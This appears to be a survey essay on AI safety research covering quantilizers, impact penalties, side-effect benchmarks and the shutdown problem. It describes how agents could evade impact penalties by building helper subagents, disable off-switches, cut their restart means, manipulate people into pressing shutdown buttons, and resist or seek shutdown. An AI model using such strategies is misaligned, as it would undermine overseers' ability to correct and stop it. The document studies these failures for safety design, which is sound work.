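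Another thread, *on wellunderstoodness*, considers a broomstick that maximizes its chance of success but must not exceed 97%. It might take over the world by a method with a 2% chance of failure, then build a deliberately unreliable bucket filler to lower its overall chance of success to 97%. Someone else in the thread objects that under the proposed rule, the broomstick would instead stop maximizing once several actions pass the threshold. That avoids the faulty bucket filler, but the designer still has to specify how the broomstick chooses among those actions.

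*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that plans so that its expected total falls within an acceptable range, then uses safety criteria to choose among the plans that achieve this. An agent that expects to make a million paperclips has met such a target even if the count might be off by a few, so it has no reason to recount. The safety criteria matter because a coin flip between no paperclips and two million has the same expected total.

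### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the better part of a distribution the designer trusts, such as what people would do if given the task. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and draws from the top 10% of the distribution, keeping their relative probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the design.

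Here is an invented distribution for the paperclip task, ranked from best to worst by the chance of ending up with exactly a million:

| Plan | People | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seize factories to build counting machines | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Hire an auditor | 1% | 10% | 0 |
| Count twice | 39% | 89.999% | 0 |
| Count once | 59.9999% | 0 | 0 |

The 0.1-quantilizer usually counts twice and stops, as careful people do. It can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so if the chance of seizing the factories was one in a million, it can rise to at most one in 100,000. A 0.01-quantilizer could make seizing them a hundred times as likely. The same limit keeps the chance of building a maximizer low, as long as the trusted distribution makes that very unlikely.

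Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of what the designer left out of the objective. If these omissions can only make outcomes worse than the objective indicates, and following the trusted distribution loses at most k points to them on average, then a q-quantilizer loses at most

k / q

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer loses at most 0.1 points to harms the designer forgot. No strategy with the same limit on how much likelier it can make any action earns more of the stated utility. But if the effects the designer forgot can also be good, with no upper limit, Carey shows that pure imitation or pure maximization offers a better guarantee.

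The limit applies to a single choice, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each step of a six-step plan separately, with q = 0.1, can make a sequence of steps a million times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan at once avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, the objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey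 points out that the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but they show how much performance can be lost when a quantilizer is built in practice.

### Whether a narrow goal needs unlimited resources

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the milk. Gallow argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their aims, but most don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

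The milk example is convincing up to the moment of delivery. After that, the agent can't deliver the milk any sooner, but it can still be unsure whether it picked up cream by mistake. If checking carries no penalty, it has the same reason to keep checking as the paperclip agent.

The dispute depends on whether checking has a cost for the agent. Some people reply to Gallow that resources would cost a superintelligence little. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which Bostrom himself says could be almost anything.

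Bostrom's conclusion seems right for an agent with only one goal and no deadline, provided that acquiring more resources doesn't endanger the goal. But a second concern can change the result even if the agent gives it very little weight. After ten recounts, the remaining doubt is one part in ten trillion, and the agent wouldn't harm people to count again if its concern for them outweighed that doubt. It might still dismantle an uninhabited planet. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a similar point about power in *AI Survival Stories*, that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals if it gives even modest weight to the people who live in them.

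Gallow also calculates that an ideally rational agent with random desires would tend to choose options that leave less to chance, which gives some support to the idea of recounting. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

An agent can want a correct count without wanting to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the reading group quotes, objects that such predictions project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines, but this argument doesn't depend on machines having that psychology.

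Other critics doubt that anyone would or should build a strict maximizer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require AI systems to maximize expected utility, and that designers can build tools with a limited scope instead. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that forcing a language model to reject every consideration except one goal would make it less creative and less capable, even at pursuing that goal. If so, developers have both commercial and safety reasons to avoid building Bostrom's agent.

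Bostrom's argument is about an idealized agent, and there appears to be no direct experimental test of it. The nearest evidence on language models concerns *goal drift*, where an agent moves away from its assigned goal. In simulated stock trading, *Technical Report* (2025) found that agents drifted further after spending longer on a different, instrumental goal. Some of the drift consisted of failing to sell stocks they had bought for the instrumental goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise explains that agents keep searching after they have found what they need because a subgoal has displaced the task. Such an agent may keep checking even if its designer penalizes every check, because it no longer weighs the checks against the original goal.

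## Penalties for changing the world

Bostrom's paperclip agent is dangerous because its objective gives no weight to anything it uses up or destroys along the way. An *impact penalty* deducts reward for changing the world, which gives the agent a reason to do its task with little disturbance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

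r(s, a) − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the penalty compares with s. The function d measures how far apart s and s′ are, and β is the weight.

A weighted penalty on irreversible changes lets an agent break eggs if the reward for making an omelette is large enough, while still keeping it from walking through a vase to save a few seconds. A flat ban would be simpler, but the agent could never make an omelette.

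An impact penalty differs from a penalty on doubt. The cleaning robot loses nothing for entering a room it hasn't confirmed is empty if everything stays as it was. It does lose reward for throwing away an old newspaper, even if it has proof that nobody wants it.

A penalty for changing the world can also depend on something the agent cannot verify, because change is measured against a baseline. Unless the baseline is the starting state, the agent has to predict what would have happened if it had not acted, and it can never check that prediction directly because it did act. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for making this prediction. An agent with a poor model could lose reward for changes it didn't cause, and might gain reward by keeping its surroundings predictable.

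### Two ways to measure change

Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under the best policy. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

One obvious penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. But this hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases loses no more reward than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over every state x:

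d(s; s′) = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The more states the agent puts out of reach, the larger the penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue them. This is *attainable utility preservation*, and its objective is

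r(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from the i-th auxiliary function after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and the goal the designer failed to write down may be one of them. In one of their grid tests, five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that hides to avoid being switched off keeps its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't deter it.

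### From damage to doing nothing

Suppose the cleaning robot stands at the lower left of this grid and the dirt is at the lower right:

| Empty | Empty | Sheet of paper | Empty | Empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | Plant | Plant | Plant | Dirt |

The agent earns 10 points for cleaning up the dirt and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes four steps, for a total of 6 points, and crushes three plants. The detour through the upper row takes six steps, for a total of 4 points, and tears the paper.

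To keep the counting short, let a state record only which of the four objects are intact. That makes 16 states. If the robot does nothing, all 16 remain within reach, because it could still break whichever objects it liked. The direct route leaves only 2, a loss of 14/16 or 0.875. The detour leaves 8, a loss of 0.5. If the penalty applies once, at the end of the trip, the options are worth:

| Weight β | Direct route | Detour | Nothing | Robot's choice |
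| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3 | 0 | Crush the plants |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | Tear the paper |
| 10 | −2.75 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

The robot takes the detour for weights between about 5.3 and 8. Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a general version of the upper limit in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Each action has a ratio, which is the agent's gain over the default action divided by the size of the penalty. Once the weight reaches the largest of these ratios, the agent always takes the default. Here the ratios are 6/0.875, or about 6.9, and 4/0.5, or 8.

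If nobody would miss the paper, a robot with a penalty weight of 10 is needlessly inactive. The formula penalizes losing the paper as much as losing any one of the plants, because either loss halves the number of reachable states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer could start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that the designer might skip over the useful range. In the grid, if the designer lowered the weight from 10 straight to 5, the robot would go from standing still to crushing the plants.

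There may also be no useful range of weights. Suppose walls lengthened the detour to eight steps and the robot still tore the paper along the way, so that the detour was worth only 2 before the penalty. The robot would then take the direct route at any weight below about 6.9 and do nothing above that, so it would never take the detour.

In Turner and colleagues' tests, the upper limit on the penalty weight λ came from how episodes ended. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. This made the penalty fraction 1 and the net reward 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never entered the goal, however harmless the route.

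### Interference and offsetting

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward for changes that other people make, so it has an incentive to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it knocked the sushi off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility knocked it off, because some states would become unreachable once the customer ate it.

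This is called *interference*. A related term, *clinginess*, describes an agent that treats all changes as its responsibility and so tries to prevent them.

The simple unreachability penalty caused no interference here only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was always at its maximum, so it didn't affect the agent's choices.

An *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In the sushi test, the customer would have eaten the sushi even without the agent, so the agent has no reason to stop them. All the penalties did well on this test with the inaction baseline.

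But the inaction baseline can make the agent undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an agent that saves it loses reward on every later step until the vase breaks. Agents using discounted relative reachability collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called *offsetting*. A version that penalized only irreversible losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

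Turner and colleagues solve this with the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that step alone. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back.

They compared the baselines in five small grids. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone:

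| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, but losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
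| Relative reachability, inaction, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, it passed the sushi, vase and crate tests with that baseline, but they had no off-switch results for the combination. They describe avoiding these failures as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent, but don't claim to have solved the whole problem.

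### Delayed effects and unsafe defaults

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The robot could also act through other people. If it talked the night guard into moving the plants, the baseline would already include the move by the time the guard made it.

The usual remedy is a *rollout*, in which the agent simulates doing nothing for several steps after its action and compares the result with doing nothing from the start. In the off-switch test, a version without rollouts failed because the agent could disable the switch on either of its first two steps, so waiting one step made almost no difference to what it could achieve. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 and waiting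 a step is worth 249. The version that passed looked nine steps ahead using a perfect model.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe a case that rollouts don't fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the task.

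Lindner and colleagues point out that this brings back offsetting. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to the inaction baseline, but people want only the door closed. According to their paper, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete, so that it would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this could also outweigh harmful side effects, and that it would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Many tasks also have no clear completion point. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and exempting only those from the pressure to undo changes.

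Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. A crash would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define a similar one for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to use the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a person as a reference point. This reference point is meant for judging performance rather than measuring change, but for a moving car it makes more sense than doing nothing.

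Rollouts have a similar weakness. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent deciding whether to jump has to simulate doing nothing after it leaves the ground, so it can't consider how it would land.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Each future task is to reach some goal state, and the agent gets more credit for goals it could reach sooner:

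extra reward = β × D × average over tasks i of γ^(Nᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of steps to goal i, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that.

On its own, this reward causes interference, because an agent that might later need the sushi has a reason to keep it from the customer. To prevent this, the method compares the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy so far. The credit for a goal depends on whichever agent would take longer to reach it. If the agent is 10 steps from a goal and the imaginary agent is 30 steps away, then with γ = 0.99 the credit is 0.74, instead of the 0.90 it would be without the comparison. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the imaginary agent can never reach a goal that requires it, so the real agent gets no credit for saving the sushi.

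Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy. The agent therefore has a reason to depart from the baseline only if doing so helps with the task.

The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a plant has a 50% chance of falling over overnight, and the method simulates the robot's night and the imaginary robot's night separately. If the robot does nothing, the plant survives in both simulations with probability 1/4. If the robot ties the plant to the wall, the probability rises to 1/2. The robot therefore gains by interfering, despite the filter.

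In the grid tests, the exact version of the method with a baseline caused no interference and no side effects. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state did badly whenever the task was irreversible. In one puzzle, it had to collect coins, which disappear when collected, so it lost the reward for reversibility anyway and pushed boxes against the walls to save time.

The exact method ran out of memory on a three-box version of this puzzle. A neural network approximation caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode on that version, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. On the sushi test, the network interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline filter and 0.05 times with it.

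### Tests in a larger world

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test called SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) says relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would need further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like SafeLife's.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, took this up for attainable utility preservation. They used a single auxiliary reward, produced by a neural network that had learned to compress each view of the game into one number. The agent earned its task reward by creating gray cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignored. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a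 penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. Turner and colleagues accept that this may hold for perfect policies, but in their experiments the penalty sometimes helped the agent learn. They suspect it acted as a kind of hint. On the second task in the table, the agent was less successful and also slower, averaging about 780 steps per episode compared with 472.

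An agent given a cruder penalty, which deducted reward for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's weight gradually during training to a final value of 0.1. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving entirely. They tested the agents in the same worlds used for training, so the results don't show how well the weight would work in new ones. The penalty also can't prevent damage the agent does while it is still learning.

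### When every action changes everything

In a chaotic environment, even a small action can eventually change a great deal. Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact penalty may therefore stop the agent from doing anything. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage, because the impact measure doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather.

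Better prediction makes this worse, because a penalty on change can grow as the agent foresees more of the consequences of crossing the room. A penalty on doubt tends to shrink as the agent learns to predict more. Lindner and colleagues don't want to restrict the agent's ability to predict, since it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. They favor Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events. Crossing the room may determine whether it rains on a particular day next month, but it hardly changes the chance of rain. In 2021 they knew of no method that had put the idea into practice.

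Their other main objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty's weight can't solve this, because the agent would shut the plant down if the weight were high and risk releasing the toxic waste if it were low. The penalty would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

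Designers can give different auxiliary goals different values, but then they have to specify what matters in the world, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative effects, measured against a stepwise inaction baseline. This should allow more beneficial changes, but in Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent penalized only for losses disabled its off-switch.

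### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati let the weight change as the agent works. After each step, the new weight is

λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 5%, one fully harmful step raises the weight as much as 19 harmless steps lower it. They prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default action is always harmless and the agent observes its losses accurately.

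Overman and Bayati compared this method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight of 0.2, on a simulated grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. The agent did harm by entering a square with animals in it, and its default action was to stay put. In a 70-step winter run, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the agent with the adjustable weight visited 36. The adjustable-weight agent also did more harm, 55 units compared with 19, which they consider the right trade-off for the season. In summer it waited less and did less harm than the fixed-weight agent. These are single runs chosen to illustrate the difference.

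An adjustable weight keeps the agent from being stuck forever, because the weight falls as long as nothing goes wrong. But the agent only learns that the weight is too low by doing harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

At the opposite extreme, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an attainable utility penalty, calculated from the agent's beliefs, above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for a larger penalty. In the grid with the plants and the paper, this rule would keep the robot where it started, because both routes destroy something.

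### Asking which changes are allowed

A person could tell the robot that the paper doesn't matter. Krakovna and colleagues, and Lindner and colleagues, both describe a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed for getting this kind of information. The agent represents the world as a list of features and knows that it is allowed to change some of them. It can ask its supervisor about the others, and the method chooses the most informative questions.

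In the grid, the robot would need permission to damage all three plants before it could take the direct route, but asking one question about the paper could be enough to allow the detour. If the answer allows it, the robot could move without becoming any more willing to crush the plants, whereas lowering the penalty's weight would make it more willing to crush them.

The drawback, according to Krakovna and colleagues, is that someone has to supply the list of features. If the list left out the plants, the robot could crush them without asking.

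Lindner and colleagues suggest combining an impact penalty with questions to the designer. The agent would consult the designer when the penalty for an action is high, especially if the action would also earn a high task reward.

### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that a capable agent can avoid these penalties by building another agent. Suppose the cleaning robot faces an attainable utility penalty with a stepwise baseline and no rollouts. It builds a second robot and programs it to wait two turns, then do the first robot's task. During those two turns, the first robot could still pursue every auxiliary goal as well as before, so switching on the second robot incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing, which is never penalized, and the second robot does the task without penalty.

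Rollouts make this harder, but Armstrong describes a program for the helper that can get around some of them. The helper preserves the first robot's abilities as long as the first robot behaves as the rollout assumes, and can do anything once the first robot behaves differently. If the rollout assumes that the first robot does nothing, the helper stays partly restricted, because the first robot is in fact doing nothing.

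With an inaction baseline, the penalty still has some effect. In Armstrong's example, the agent wants to reach a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily it could press a red one. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so taking it would let the agent press the red button quickly and would incur a penalty. The agent can avoid this by sending a helper along the short route, provided that the helper wouldn't obey an order to press the red button. The agent would still be penalized if the helper pressed it. The restriction on gaining the power to press the red button has therefore weakened to a restriction on pressing it.

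A penalty on losing abilities is harder to evade, because the agent can't give its legs to an independent helper without losing the ability to reach the red button. But it can still evade the penalty by using a helper that obeys its orders.

The agent may not need a helper. If it disabled its ability to turn, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. Armstrong argues more generally that these penalties measure what the agent could do later, so the agent can reduce them by restricting its own future actions.

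None of the agents in the grid tests could build anything, so those results don't bear on the argument. A larger set of auxiliary goals would make a suitable helper harder to design, because the helper would have to leave the first agent's ability to pursue each goal roughly unchanged. Armstrong replies that the helper is worth building if the total penalty, even if it isn't zero, is smaller than the one the agent would incur by doing the job itself.

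## Shutdown and the wish to be sure of it

A robot that builds a helper causes trouble for an off button as well as for an impact penalty. If someone switches off the cleaning robot and its helper carries on working, the shutdown has achieved little. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made this part of what they call the *shutdown problem*. They list five conditions that an agent's objective should meet:

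1. The agent shuts down if someone presses its button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The third condition exists because an agent that wanted to be off but couldn't reach the button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, omits this condition because it could be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

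### What counts as off

The fourth condition is the hardest to certify because it is much harder to tell whether everything the robot set in motion has stopped than to see whether the robot itself has stopped moving. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has started to put up a building. If it abandons its heavy machinery as soon as someone presses the button, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down what it built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. A register of helpers can show that every listed helper has stopped, but not that the list is complete.

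Soares and colleagues leave open how much effort the agent should put into making sure that it could shut down if asked, but they warn against telling it to make sure "at all costs". Such an agent might spend valuable resources "verifying and reverifying" its ability to shut down, much as the paperclip agent recounts its paperclips.

### A score for staying off

Suppose a designer scores the cleaning robot by the probability that it stays off once it has switched off. People sometimes restart it, so with invented numbers its options might be:

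| Plan | Chance of staying off |
| --- | --- |
| Switch off at once | 0.98 |
| Disable the means of restart, then switch off | 0.999 |

The robot therefore wipes its backups or cuts its charging cable before switching off, even though nothing was wrong with its first plan. The missing 2% consists of mornings when the owner would turn it back on to clean the floors, and the objective treats the owner's control over the robot as a source of doubt.

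Discounting limits how long the robot will spend disabling the restart. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot would disable it if that took one step, but not if it took two. At 0.9999, it would spend up to about 190 steps. A designer could instead score only whether the robot switches off tonight. The robot would then gain nothing by tampering with the restart, though it might still test the button a few times first.

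### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work out of such an agent, its designers put obstacles between it and its shutdown button. For example, they might lock the button in a safe and offer to open the safe in exchange for completed tasks. If the agent learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

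Part of their argument is that an agent that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking them forever, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. They add that an agent might wrongly believe it has made the paperclips, but perhaps can't wrongly believe it has shut down, because any thinking agent can be certain that it exists.

Both points are about what happens after shutdown, but the robot cuts its charging cable before it. Goldstein and Robinson recognize this kind of danger. An agent worried that its first attempt to shut down will fail, and that people will prevent a second, might disempower them before it tries. If it regards all its copies as itself, it might try to destroy the whole world to be sure that every copy is off. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is "asleep". They think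 an agent that wants a permanent shutdown may have less reason to do such things. But the robot in the example above tampers with the restart because it wants the shutdown to last.

They reply that an agent faces a trade-off, since people may respond to an attack by keeping it from its goal. A reasonable attempt at shutdown would then be more reliable. Suppose that in the example, people who catch the robot tampering keep it running, which scores 0. Tampering then raises the robot's expected score only if the chance of being caught is below about 1.9%. This should deter a robot that is likely to be caught, but not one that is confident nobody is watching.

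Goldstein and Robinson also point out that people who notice an attack could let the agent shut down immediately. That would end the danger, but an agent that expected this response would no longer be deterred from attacking. For example, a robot that scores 0.98 when caught and 0.999 otherwise loses nothing by trying.

Soares and colleagues worry mainly that agents like this would manipulate people. Goldstein and Robinson respond that an agent that misbehaves in order to be switched off has at least failed safely, so its designers can change its surroundings and try again. The designers could also punish misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, leaving the agent on but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. Or they could use shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, then deploy agents with ordinary goals, though the deployed agents would lack the tripwire.

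Their argument about helpers is less convincing. They expect a shutdown-seeking agent to build safe helpers for the same reasons that people want safe AI. But an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what a helper does afterwards, as long as the helper doesn't interfere before then.

### Negative rewards

A designer can accidentally make an agent seek its own shutdown. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. The agent receives no reward after that, so death has a value of zero. This makes death the worst outcome if all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they are all negative. They prove that an agent with negative rewards will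 take an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available.

A large, constant penalty on doubt could have the same effect, although they didn't study such penalties. Suppose the cleaning robot earns at most 1 point per step and loses 100 points times the probability that something it hasn't verified is wrong. If that probability never falls below 2%, even in the corridor, each step is worth at most −1. At γ = 0.99, carrying on forever is worth at most −100 and being off is worth 0, so the robot switches itself off. In the worked model it could escape the penalty by waiting outside the office, but here the penalty applies in every state, so the robot can escape it only by shutting down.

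The designer could add 2 points to every step. In most reinforcement learning problems, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best, but here it makes continuing worth 100 points, so the robot now has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Martin and colleagues treat death as permanent. If people instead restart the robot 2% of the time and then keep it running, switching off is worth about −2. Spending one more step to cut the chance of a restart to 0.1% is worth more, about −1.1, so the robot disables the restart, as it did when its score was the probability of staying off.

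Experience can't reassure such an agent, because it never observes its own termination. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that learns about its environment grows more confident that it is safe each time it survives a risk. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that its wiring is harmless and that the wiring has a 10% chance of causing a fatal short circuit each night. After surviving ten nights, it puts the probability that the wiring is dangerous at only about 26%. A robot that wanted to be terminated might conclude that the wiring wouldn't do it and look for something more drastic.

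*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) classes Martin and colleagues' agent as not resisting shutdown, under a definition that allows temporary resistance if the agent shuts down later. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might make an agent destroy itself before it becomes intelligent enough to be dangerous. They also warn that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to end is a significant design challenge.

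### Utility indifference

A different approach is to make the agent not care whether anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues analyze a version of a technique by Stuart Armstrong called *utility indifference*. The agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button

U_S + f if somebody does

where U_N is the utility of its ordinary goal, U_S rewards shutting down, and f is a compensation term:

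f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

Whatever action the agent takes first, the right compensation makes its expected value the same whether or not the shutdown button is then pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will then accept no loss, however small, to change the probability of a press. Without that compensation, the agent would give something up to prevent or cause the press, depending on which case was worth more.

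Unfortunately, it also accepts no loss to make sure that shutdown works. Suppose the cleaning robot is building a helper and could fit it with a receiver for the stop signal, which uses up time worth 0.1 points. A helper that keeps running after a press scores −1,000 under U_S:

| | With receiver | Without receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary work, if nobody presses | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown score U_S, if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
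| Compensation f | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 9.9 | 10 |

The compensation cancels the −1,000, so the robot leaves the receiver out. It would do the same if the score were −1,000,000. Indifference removes the robot's motive to check even once, as well as its motive to check endlessly.

The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. In an example from *Corrigibility*, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values the plan at 10. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". They think replacing the agent's conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this problem, but they see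 the neglect of helpers as fairly central to the technique.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a later design that includes a penalty term and rules out helpers that nobody can shut down. The design meets the paper's six conditions only if several assumptions hold, including that the designers take certain physical precautions and that the world is "friendly" to the agent's incentive to avoid the penalty. This design restores a penalty for neglecting the helper, so the designer again has to decide how much checking the penalty should prompt.

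Goldstein and Robinson object that training an agent to have the exact weighting that indifference requires would be considerably harder than rewarding an agent for shutting down.

### The off-switch game

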